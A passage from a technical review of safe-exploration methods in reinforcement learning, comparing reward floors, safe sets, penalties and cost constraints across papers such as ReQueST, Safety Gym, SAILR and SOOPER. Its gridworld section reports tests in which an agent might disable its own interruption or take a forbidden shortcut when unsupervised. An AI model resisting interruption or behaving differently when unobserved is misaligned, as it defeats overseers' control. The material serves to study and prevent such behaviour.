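In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) tested ReQueST on a map with a goal in one corner and a trap near the opposite one. In training, the agent started beside the goal, so it had no reason to go near the trap. In the test, it started beside the trap. Methods that collected feedback only on real behaviour in training never learned about the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap.

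The task favoured the method. A program that knew the right answers stood in for the person. The software could also place the imagined agent anywhere on the map, even in places it could not have reached, and Reddy and colleagues designed the task so that this freedom would help.

The agent can get an unsafe state labelled without entering it, but it may enter one while collecting data for its model of the environment. Reddy and colleagues used random movement to collect this data and acknowledge the risk. They reply that the same model can serve many later tasks, which spreads the risk across them. Reusing the model helps little, however, if the first accident destroys the robot.

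In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) had people steer the agent carefully instead of using random movement. The agent's task was to collect three apples in a simulated 3D arena. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours steering it around the arena while trying not to fall off the edge. One contractor then spent ten hours watching model-generated clips and drawing a curve for each to show how good or bad every moment was.

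A standard learning agent collected all three, but only after falling off the edge more than 900 times, even in the best case. The ReQueST agent collected two on average, with 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training, all of them the contractors' mistakes. When Rahtz and colleagues removed every run that contained a fall and repeated the process, the final agent was about as safe as before. The agent can therefore learn about the edge from data that contains no falls.

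This works only if people can explore safely themselves and can recognise danger in a video. It also helps if danger comes with some warning. An agent can detect that it is getting close to an edge, but a robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor is in a safe state until it lets go. Rahtz and colleagues also point out that future AI systems might cause harm in ways that people can't recognise.

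### Comparing recorded runs

The method of Li, Ruan and Geng asks people for less. They see two recorded runs, say which was safer, and label each one safe or unsafe. From these answers, the software learns a cost Ĉ for every run, with the limit fixed at zero. The usual model for such comparisons is

Pr(run 1 is the safer) = exp(Ĉ₂) / [exp(Ĉ₁) + exp(Ĉ₂)]

Li, Ruan and Geng found that this model ranks runs correctly but underestimates how bad the worst ones are. Suppose the true limit is 25, nine runs cost 10 each, and in the tenth the robot hits an obstacle and loses control, for a total cost of 200. The average is 29, which is over the limit. A model that estimated the tenth run's cost at 40 would still rank and label every run correctly, but its average would be 13, so the policy would be wrongly classified as safe.

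To fix this, they train the model to place unsafe runs at least a certain distance above the limit. While the agent learns, the software adjusts this distance so that the share of runs it predicts to be unsafe matches the share people label unsafe.

They compared the methods on a simulated robot that had to reach a target without hitting obstacles, with a limit of 20 on average cost.

| Source of the constraint | Reward | True cost |
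|---|---|---|
| Given to the agent | 23.50 | 20.70 |
| Learned with the usual comparison model | 24.26 | 26.97 |
| Learned with the added distance | 23.41 | 18.50 |

The usual model led to a policy that met the learned limit but broke the true one. The new method achieved results close to those possible when the constraint is known, but it used 20,000 answers. A program computed these answers from the true costs, so they lacked the errors and inconsistencies that real people would have introduced.

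This approach needs examples of unsafe behaviour, because people can compare only runs that have taken place. In the experiments, most of the recorded runs came from an agent trained with the true costs. Operators without a specification would have no such agent, so they would need a simulator or records of past accidents.

### Learning constraints from text

*Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (Chua, Wang and Yao, 2025) infers rules from text examples of good and bad behaviour. A bad example might be a reply that insults the user in a dialogue, or drinking poison in a text game. The software estimates the probability that each action breaks a rule, and the agent maximises its reward minus a penalty proportional to that probability.

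In the test, the agent read messages such as "You are in room (2, 1)" and had to reach the far corner of a 5-by-5 grid. One cell was dangerous at first, and a second became dangerous during training. These are the results for agents built on DistilBERT, a small language model, before the second cell became dangerous.

| Constraint | Runs that reached the goal safely | Violations per run |
|---|---|---|
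| None | 29.6% | 1.34 |
| Learned from examples | 20% | 0 |
| Written by hand | 90% | 0.08 |

The learned constraint prevented every violation before and after the change, but agents trained with it reached the goal less often than agents with no constraint. The spread of the results implies that two of the ten trained agents always succeeded and the other eight never did. An agent that never moves also has no violations, so the perfect safety record may come from a constraint that was too broad.

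A simpler version without a language model reduced violations per run from 1.76 to 0.83 before the change and from 2.59 to 1.52 after it. Its success rate stayed at about 20%.

Despite the paper's title, the learned constraint in these experiments is a set of probabilities, not a sentence that someone could read and correct. The agent doesn't have to enter danger to learn this constraint, but then someone must supply the bad examples. Chua and colleagues generated them from the known positions of the dangerous cells, and generated new ones when the second cell became dangerous.

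### A language model that writes its own rules

Gallego's method produces rules that people can read. The agent is a language model that receives a description of the environment and a reward, but isn't told what is dangerous. In each round, it plans three episodes, and a checking program marks the dangerous steps with a one-bit warning that doesn't indicate what was wrong or how serious it was. The model then uses this record to rewrite a list of at most ten rules, which is all it carries into the next round.

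The AI Safety Gridworlds are suitable for this test because each has a visible reward and a hidden performance measure that represents what the designers want. In the box example, pushing the box straight into the corner earns a visible reward of 45 but a hidden score of 35. The detour earns 43 on both measures.

Gallego compared this agent with one that reviewed its episodes the same way but received no warnings. The table shows median hidden scores for Claude Sonnet 4.6 after three rounds.

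| Gridworld | Hidden danger | With warnings | Reward only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side Effects | Pushing the box into a corner | 43 | 35 |
| Off Switch | Pressing a button that stops people from interrupting the agent | 42 | 38 |
| Absent Supervisor | Taking a forbidden shortcut when nobody is watching | 25 | 17 |
| Boat Race | Going round the track the wrong way | 20 | −10 |
| Whisky and Gold | Picking up an item that makes later actions random | 44 | 44 |

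With Gemini 3 Flash, the agent that received warnings scored 41 on Absent Supervisor, the best safe result. The paper's text also reports 41 for Claude, but its full results show a median of 25.

Gallego concludes that reviewing reward alone makes an agent less safe, and cites the boat race, where the agent started in the right direction but had reversed by the third round. However, the agent's visible reward also fell, from 10 to −5, so it seems to have misjudged how to earn reward rather than gained reward by acting less safely. The box environment is better evidence, because the agent without warnings earned more visible reward there than the safe agent did.

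The agent has to enter a dangerous state to learn that it is dangerous. In one set of runs with Claude, the agent triggered two or three warnings in the first round on four of the five gridworlds, and none in later rounds. On the fifth, the boat race, it triggered no warnings only because its first plan was already safe. Entering dangerous states is harmless in a gridworld, but a physical robot might not survive the first round.

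The rules are also narrower than they look, because they describe where the harm happened more than why. For the box, the model wrote that entering the cell from the north is dangerous and entering from the west is safe. That is correct on this map, but the danger is pushing a box into a corner, and the safe direction could be different on another map. For the off switch, the model wrote that the button's cell is a hazard but didn't mention interruption. Gallego nonetheless describes such rules as correct reasoning about safety.

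Someone also has to build the checking program, which used the hidden measure in these tests. Gallego argues that recognising a dangerous step is easier than writing a rule that prevents it. The method tolerates some false warnings. When half of all harmless steps triggered them, the average hidden score fell by only 15%, though it fell by 59% on Absent Supervisor. Gallego did not test missed warnings and expects them to be worse. A hazard that never triggers a warning would stay unguarded, because nothing would prompt the model to write a rule about it.

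## Can the two definitions be converted into each other or combined?

In their 2011 workshop paper, Moldovan and Abbeel fit reward floors and safe sets into one formula. The agent has two rewards, one that encourages exploration and one that measures safety, and it solves the problem

maximise E[total exploration reward] subject to E[total safety reward] ≥ b

The choice of safety reward determines which definition of safety the agent follows. The exploration reward can be any function of states and actions. In one test on terrain, it was larger for moves that would reveal more unseen squares.

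For a reward floor, the safety reward is the ordinary task reward, and b is (1 − α)V(π₀). For a safe set, a run ends at the first violation, and the agent receives a safety reward of 1 if it finishes the run without a violation. The expected total safety reward is then the probability of staying in the safe set, and b is the minimum probability the operators require.

| Route | Safety reward if it is the robot's pay | Safety reward if it is 1 for a run without a violation |
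|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 |
| B | 14 | 0 |
| C | 11.88 | 0.99 |
| D | Somewhere between 0 and 15 | 1 |

Setting b = 9 for pay gives a reward floor that allows B. Setting b = 0.99 for the share of runs without a violation gives a safe set with a 1% tolerance, which rules out B and allows the rest.

The right-hand column can't be calculated from the rewards, so the formula does not derive one definition from the other. It does let us use an algorithm written for one definition with the other, though the results can be strange. Suppose we gave the running-total algorithm the right-hand column as its reward and set α = 0.01. Each run of A would add 0.01 to the budget, and each run of B would use up 0.99. After 99 harmless runs of A, the algorithm would allow the robot a trip through the staff-only area.

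The average in the formula also covers the agent's uncertainty about its environment. If the robot is 99% sure that a door leads to a permitted corridor, always using the door satisfies b = 0.99. But if the door actually leads to the staff-only area, the robot will enter that area on every run.

When the agent knows how its environment works, both definitions become simple conditions on how often it does what. Let n(s, a) be the expected number of times that a policy takes action a in state s. A reward floor and a strict safe set then require

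Σ n(s, a) · r(s, a) ≥ (1 − α)V(π₀) and n(s, a) = 0 in every unsafe state s

Both conditions are linear in the visit counts n(s, a), so standard optimisation software can impose them together. Dividing n(s, a) by the total number of visits to s then gives the policy. If the agent is unsure where its actions lead, the problem is NP-hard, even if the agent knows every reward. Moldovan and Abbeel's efficient approximation keeps the linear form and subtracts a correction for uncertainty, as in their 2012 method. They expected it to handle environments with 10,000 states or more.

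### Deriving safe states from a floor on each reward

Operators may not need to list unsafe states if the reward drops sharply whenever something goes wrong. Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2008), used this idea for controlling industrial plants. They call a transition fatal if its single reward is below a threshold τ, and they classify states accordingly:

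- A state is supercritical if no policy can guarantee that a fatal transition will never follow.
- A state is critical if it is not supercritical but at least one action there is fatal or might lead to a supercritical state.
- All other states are safe.

The critical and safe states together are the recoverable states, worked out from a number instead of a list.

Their test was a simplified simulation of a gas turbine. More fuel produces more power, but at high output the combustion chamber hums, and heavy humming can damage the turbine. At each step the controller raises or lowers the fuel level by 0.05 or leaves it alone. If the new fuel level is f′ and the humming was h, the new humming and the reward are

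h′ = max(2f′h, f′/5)

r = 4f′² − [(h′ − f′/5) / 5]²

With τ = −1, any reward below −1 counts as fatal. Suppose the turbine has a fuel level of 0.80 and a humming of 4, and the controller cuts the fuel at every step from then on.

| Step | Fuel | Humming | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.80 | 4.0 | 1.97 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 6.0 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 8.4 | −0.77 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 10.9 | −2.97 |

The starting state has a reward of 1.97, much more than the 1.166 per step that the best policy averages. But it is supercritical, because no sequence of actions can prevent a fatal transition by the third step.

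To keep out of such states, the agent needs a backup policy that leads it back to familiar, safe ones. This can be the plant's existing controller. If there isn't a suitable one, the agent can learn a backup policy by maximising the lowest reward still to come instead of the total:

Q(s, a) = min over possible s′ of min[r, max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)]

The agent also learns a safety function, which estimates the lowest reward it would receive if it took a given action and then followed the backup policy. The agent tries an action only if this estimate is acceptable. It explores outwards from the starting state, trying every action it estimates to be safe at one distance before going further.

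Hans and colleagues ran two versions. One used a hand-written backup policy that raised the fuel level when it was below 0.4 and lowered it when it was above. The other learned its backup policy from a teacher's record of 324 transitions. Neither version had a fatal transition, and both covered large parts of the state space. Because the teacher's record was short, the learned backup policy was less safe than it could have been, so the second agent judged some actions unsafe too early and explored a smaller area. A standard learning algorithm then found a policy with the optimal average reward of 1.166 using the data from either version. The paper does not report the reward collected during exploration.

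### A floor on each reward and a floor on the total

A floor on the total reward would not have protected the turbine. If the baseline averages 1.166 per step and α = 0.1, each baseline step adds 0.117 to the budget, and the fatal transition in the table would use up about 4.02. The floor would therefore allow one fatal transition after 35 baseline steps, assuming the turbine still worked afterwards.

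A floor on each reward gives little protection against poor performance. For example, a turbine with no fuel never has a fatal transition, even though its reward is 0 at every step. Raising the floor, τ, does not solve this, because a good policy needs some steps with a low reward. At a fuel level of 0.55 or more, the humming grows by at least 10% per step, so every controller must sometimes reduce the fuel level to 0.5 or less, where the reward is at most 1. If τ were above 1, every policy would eventually have a fatal transition, even the best one, which has an average reward of 1.166.

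The conversion works for the turbine because its designers made the reward fall when the humming became dangerous. It fails in the depot, where a floor on the pay for each run would still allow route B.

### Can a large penalty replace the safe set?

Engineers can also convert in the other direction, by turning a list of unsafe states into a change in the reward. Thomas, Luo and Ma treat a violation as permanent. In their modified problem, the agent stays in the unsafe state for ever and receives −C at every step. If rewards otherwise lie between r_min and r_max, the best policy takes only safe actions when

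C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H* − r_max

H* is the greatest number of steps between entering an irrecoverable state and the violation. An agent heading for a violation can collect at most r_max per step for H* steps before it starts to receive −C. An agent that stays safe collects at least r_min at every step. The condition on C makes the safe agent's total reward larger.

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the formula gives the following minimum penalties.

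| Longest delay before a violation, H* | Penalty per step must exceed |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 1.7 |
| 500 | 151 |

A small penalty is enough when violations come quickly, because the agent also loses all its later reward. The depot robot keeps receiving reward after crossing the staff-only area, so the figures do not apply to it.

The proof assumes that the engineers have listed every unsafe state and that each action has one certain outcome. When outcomes are random, a penalty discourages risky actions but doesn't forbid them. Route C earns 1.88 more reward than A on average, before any penalty, and leads to a crossing on 1% of runs, so a robot that maximises average reward prefers A only if the penalty per crossing exceeds 188. The smaller the chance of a crossing, the larger the penalty has to be, so no fixed penalty is large enough for every small risk. If the chance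 were 0.01%, the penalty would have to exceed 18,800.

The paper's appendix outlines an extension to random outcomes, meant to keep the agent away from actions whose risk of a violation is at least p. Let q be the least chance that such an action leads to a violation within H steps. The extension does not work as written, because its formula for C requires qγ^H to be greater than p, but the appendix also notes that q can't be greater than p.

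Even when outcomes are deterministic, the result describes the best policy, which a learning agent has not yet found. The agent in the experiments collected its first data by acting at random, and a penalty can't stop an agent from entering a state it doesn't know to be unsafe. Thomas, Luo and Ma also prove a guarantee for learned models, which applies if the agent's predictions always include the true outcome and some action has a high enough value in the worst predicted case. Far from its data, the agent's predictions may be so broad that no action qualifies. In practice, they used average predictions because using the worst case had made the agent too cautious to explore. A larger penalty C led to fewer violations during training but slower learning.

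*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* compared penalties with constraints on a simulated humanoid robot that had to squat without its base dropping below 0.4 metres. An ordinary learning algorithm with a well-chosen penalty was about as safe as the paper's constrained method and earned similar reward. But the right penalty depended heavily on the task, and the paper gives no way to choose it beforehand. In a drone task, raising the penalties made training unstable.

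### Turning a safe set into a limit on cost

Many algorithms accept only a limit on average cost, so engineers who start with a safe set have to convert it into one. The same 2026 paper gives a method for an episode of T steps in which the operators accept a probability δ of leaving the safe set. Each unsafe step costs 1 − δ/T, and each safe step costs −δ/T. If the expected total cost is zero or less, the expected number of unsafe steps is at most δ, and so is the probability of leaving the safe set. The reverse does not hold. A policy can keep that probability within δ and still exceed the cost limit, because a long violation adds to the cost at every step.

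Discounting weakens the guarantee further by giving late violations less weight. For the humanoid's 500-step episodes, with δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.999, the paper's formula guarantees only that the probability of a violation is at most 6.5%. With γ = 0.99, the bound is about 150%, which guarantees nothing. Engineers can compensate by tightening the cost limit, but this makes the agent more cautious than the operators asked.

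The paper used costs despite these drawbacks because training directly on the probability tended to stall. This may be because the agent then learns only whether a whole episode was safe, not which steps caused a problem.

A cost limit is equivalent to a limit on the probability of entering an unsafe state if the agent incurs a cost of 1 when it first enters one and no cost afterwards. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, prove this for environments where the agent can never leave an unsafe state. Their proof includes discounting, with the probability defined as a weighted average over runs of different lengths. The assumption that the agent can't leave fits a walking robot whose episode ends when it falls. A robot that can leave the staff-only area and enter it again would need a record of whether it had already incurred the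 cost.

### Should safety be separate from the reward?

Ray and colleagues argue that the choice between penalties and constraints matters, even if the two can sometimes produce the same policy, and that a safety specification should be separate from the reward. They built Safety Gym, a set of 18 simulated tasks, around this idea. In each task, one of three robots has to reach a goal, press a button or push a box, at one of two levels of difficulty. It earns reward for the task and receives a separate cost signal for unsafe behaviour, such as running into clutter. The layout changes at random in every episode, so the robot can't memorise a safe route.

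They object to a fixed penalty for two reasons. First, designers cannot work out which penalty will produce the level of safety they want. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. Second, a penalty that leads to a safe final policy does nothing to ensure safety during training.

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced the tasks, illustrates the first objection with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. Suppose careful driving allows 10 trips a day, while reckless driving allows 15 and causes one collision. If each trip pays 10, reckless driving earns an extra 50, so a fine of 60 deters it. If each trip pays 20, reckless driving earns an extra 100, and the same fine no longer deters it. A limit on collisions would stay correct whatever the pay.

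A common way to enforce such a limit is to keep adjusting the fine. With λ as the fine per unit of cost and η as a small step size, the algorithm repeatedly sets

λ ← max(0, λ + η · [C(π) − d])

The penalty rises while the policy's cost C(π) is above the limit d and falls while it is below. In Ray and colleagues' tests, algorithms that adjust the penalty this way did better than Constrained Policy Optimization, a more elaborate method that calculates a new penalty at every update.

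Adjusting the penalty answers their first objection but not their second, because the algorithm has to observe collisions before it can detect that the penalty is too low. They acknowledge that the constrained framework does not by itself provide a way for an agent to satisfy its constraints while exploring.

Ray and colleagues also reject reward floors, arguing that a minimum return, like any measure based on a single reward, mixes up task performance and safety. This criticism is fair for a floor that lets the depot robot use route B, but weaker for the chemical plant, where lost revenue is the harm the operators want to prevent. Engineers can also express a reward floor in Ray and colleagues' own framework by defining the cost as the negative of the reward and setting d = −F.

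Critics reply that someone still has to write the cost function, so constraints only move the problem of specifying what people want. Ray and colleagues answer that software can learn costs from human judgements, just as it can learn rewards. They also conjecture, but did not test, that a learned prohibition would be easier to reuse than a learned reward. A reward for assembling one product is little help in assembling another, but a rule against striking people applies to both.

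Evan Hubinger, an AI alignment researcher, takes a different view in a discussion on the forum LessWrong and would generally count constraints as part of the objective, "only specified slightly differently". On this view, constrained learning is mainly a way to state what people want, and it concerns safe exploration only insofar as it limits what the agent tries during training.

Hubinger separates two kinds of exploration. In the first, an agent gathers information that helps it earn more reward within the same episode, as when it looks around a maze before choosing a path. Ordinary training already rewards this. In the second, designers make the agent try things that will help only in later episodes, which can reduce its reward in the current one. Hubinger describes current research on safe exploration as trying to make the second kind less damaging to the reward. If the objective already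 includes every constraint, this definition resembles a reward floor.

Another participant in the discussion suggests measuring safety by regret. If catastrophes reduce reward so much that they dominate the total regret, any algorithm with low regret must avoid them. This works only if the reward fully reflects how bad those catastrophes are.

Aray, a commenter who worked on Safety Gym, largely agrees with Hubinger's comments and expects the line between accidents and other undesirable behaviour to blur. A robot arm that crashes into a table has had an accident, but operators also want it to avoid movements that wear out its joints. A graded cost can represent both, whereas a list of safe states has to class each state as either safe or unsafe.

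Hubinger's view is a reasonable account of what people want from the finished agent, but even there constraints and fixed penalties are not fully interchangeable. Suppose the depot had only routes A and B, and the operators allowed a crossing on at most 1% of runs. The most rewarding permitted policy takes B on exactly 1% of runs. A reward-maximising robot always takes B if the penalty per crossing is below 4, and always takes A if it is above 4. At exactly 4, every mixture of the two routes gives the same expected reward, so the robot has no reason to prefer one. No fixed penalty therefore makes it choose to take B on exactly 1% of runs.

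### What a "safe baseline policy" usually means

Several algorithms use both a baseline policy and a limit on harm, but most of them do not combine the two definitions, because they treat a baseline as safe if it rarely enters unsafe states or has a low cost. Wagener and colleagues state that they do not assume their baseline earns a high reward. In CUCRL2, by contrast, the baseline matters because of the reward it earns.

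A depot robot that stays parked all day is a safe baseline in the usual sense, but it earns no reward. A floor at 90% of its reward would therefore be zero, and any policy whose reward is never negative would meet it.

*Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2014) introduces PI-SRL, an early combination of the two definitions. The agent begins by imitating the baseline and storing states with the action taken in each. In a new state, it finds the nearest stored state and takes the same action with a little random noise added, which sometimes leads to a better action. If no stored state is close enough, the agent treats the new state as risky and hands control to the baseline until it returns to familiar states.

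The size of the noise sets the level of risk. With no noise, a robot helicopter would never crash but would never improve. Adding a lot of noise would let it learn new manoeuvres but make it crash more often. The method assumes every dangerous state is unfamiliar, but a robot that has often driven safely near the edge of a loading bay might treat a position just over the edge as familiar. The algorithm sets no limit on the probability of an accident and no floor on reward. García and Fernández applied it to car parking, pole balancing, helicopter hovering and running a simulated company. In the company task, the accident was bankruptcy, so poor performance and harm largely coincided.

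### Taking over when an action adds too much risk

SAILR, the algorithm of Wagener and colleagues, gives the baseline control when the agent proposes an action that is much riskier than what the baseline would do. Let q(s, a) be the estimated probability of a violation if the agent takes action a in state s and the baseline acts from then on, with later violations discounted. Let q(s, π₀) be the same probability if the baseline chooses the action too. The baseline takes over when

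q(s, a) − q(s, π₀) > η

where η is now a threshold that the operators choose. Comparing risks in this way matters in states where the baseline is likely to fail as well. A rule that blocked every action with a risk above 10%, for example, would hand control to the baseline even if the baseline was certain to crash.

During training, each takeover counts as the end of the episode and gives the agent a reward of −1. The agent therefore learns to avoid takeovers, and the operators can eventually remove the mechanism. This works because every state has at least one action that the rule permits. Otherwise, the agent might learn to collect a lot of reward and take the penalty at the end.

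If the estimates of q are exact, the risk during training is at most

baseline's risk + η / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, a threshold of η = 0.01 could add 100 percentage points to the risk. To keep the increase to at most one point, operators would have to set η to 0.0001.

Once training has found a policy within ε of the best possible in the modified problem, that policy's reward in the real environment satisfies

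V(π) ≥ V(π′) − 2P(π′) / (1 − γ) − ε

for any comparison policy π′, where P(π′) is the discounted probability that π′ would trigger a takeover. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and the comparison policy triggers a takeover with probability 1%, the trained policy may earn up to 2 less than it, plus ε, on a scale that runs to 100. The bound is useless for a policy that nearly always triggers a takeover.

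The theorem also gives a reward guarantee relative to the baseline. A deterministic baseline never triggers a takeover, because its own actions add no risk. Setting π′ = π₀ therefore gives V(π) ≥ V(π₀) − ε, so the trained policy earns at most ε less than the baseline and is almost as safe. But the guarantee applies only after training has succeeded, so the agent may earn far less than the baseline while it learns.

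In simulated robot tasks, SAILR produced only a small fraction of the unsafe training runs that standard methods did. The policies it learned earned competitive rewards and stayed safe without the takeover mechanism. Wendl and colleagues object that the guarantee of good performance depends on takeovers becoming rare, which the theory does not ensure.

### Spending an unused cost allowance

DOPE, a 2022 algorithm by Bura and colleagues, starts from a baseline whose average cost is below the limit. It uses the baseline until it has enough data to find another policy that meets the limit even under a pessimistic estimate of cost. Among such policies, it chooses the one with the highest optimistic estimate of reward. With high probability, every episode satisfies the cost limit, and average regret shrinks over time. The method is practical only for small environments with a finite number of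 states and actions.

SOOPER, the 2026 algorithm of Wendl and colleagues, extends this approach to robots with continuous measurements. Its baseline comes from a simulator or recorded data, and it must meet the cost limit in every environment that the agent considers possible. Leaving out discounting, the agent may take an action if

cost so far + highest plausible cost if the baseline takes over after this action < d

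Suppose the limit is 25 and the agent has already accumulated a cost of 10. The agent may take an action if the baseline would add at most 12 afterward. If the baseline might add 16, the agent may not take the action, and the baseline takes over at once. The test resembles CUCRL2's budget test, except that the agent draws on its remaining cost allowance instead of surplus reward.

SOOPER also uses the baseline's reward. It trains its policy in a learned model of the environment, where an imagined run ends whenever the baseline would take over. The agent then receives a low estimate of the reward the baseline would have earned from there. It therefore tries to avoid a takeover only if it expects to do better than the baseline. A bonus for uncertain situations encourages it to collect data that will allow a wider range of policies later.

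Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. They also prove that regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average reward approaches that of the best permitted policy. By comparison, ActSafe, by As, Sukhija and colleagues, guarantees a good policy only at the end of training. The proofs by Wendl and colleagues assume that the environment changes smoothly and that the baseline incurs no more cost from any state than the best permitted policy would.

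The experiments used neural networks, which the proofs do not cover. On five simulated tasks, the experimenters trained the baselines with slightly wrong physics and then let the agents learn with the correct physics. SOOPER was the only method to stay within the cost limit on every task, and it earned at least as much reward as any other method that met the limit. It also stayed within the limit when balancing a pole using only small greyscale images.

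Wendl and colleagues then trained SOOPER on a real remote-controlled racing car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres and received new commands 60 times a second. Delays in the steering and position measurements made the car hard to predict. The baseline came from a physics simulator. In five training runs on the car, SOOPER roughly doubled the baseline's reward while the average cost stayed within the limit.

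### Can an agent obey both rules while it learns?

None of these four algorithms enforces both a reward floor and a safe set during learning. SAILR limits the probability of a violation. DOPE and SOOPER limit average cost, and that limit becomes a safe set only after a conversion like the ones above. SOOPER comes closest to protecting reward as well, because it also limits total regret. But this still allows large losses in early episodes, when the bonus for uncertainty may lead the agent to earn less than the baseline.

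Operators could add a running-total floor by saving up first. Suppose that SOOPER's regret after n exploratory episodes is at most C√n. The calculation of the peak shortfall for bandits then also applies here. For the depot robot, if C = 30, α = 0.1 and route D turns out to be the best permitted route, with an average of 12, the robot would need

30² / [4 × 1 × (1 + 2)] = 75

runs of route A before it started to explore. Those runs also respect the safe set, so the robot would obey both rules with high probability. None of the four papers includes this step. SOOPER's theorem gives only the rate at which regret grows, so operators would have to find a value for C themselves.

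Another option is to put a shield around the agent and run a reward-floor algorithm on the remaining actions. In the depot, a strict shield removes routes B and C, so the robot can no longer use B to build up its budget faster. The floor then allows one run of D for every nine of A. The reward test must account for the shield's effects. If the shield stops the robot mid-run and it earns nothing, that run uses up 9 of the budget. CUCRL2 would also require every policy to reach every state eventually, even with the shield in place.

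Both approaches need a baseline that meets both standards. If route A crossed the staff-only area, the shield would block it, leaving the robot only D, which might earn nothing. Parking at the dock would keep the robot in the safe set but would also earn nothing. With no permitted way to guarantee a reward of 9 per run, the robot could not start exploring until someone found a safe policy that earned enough.
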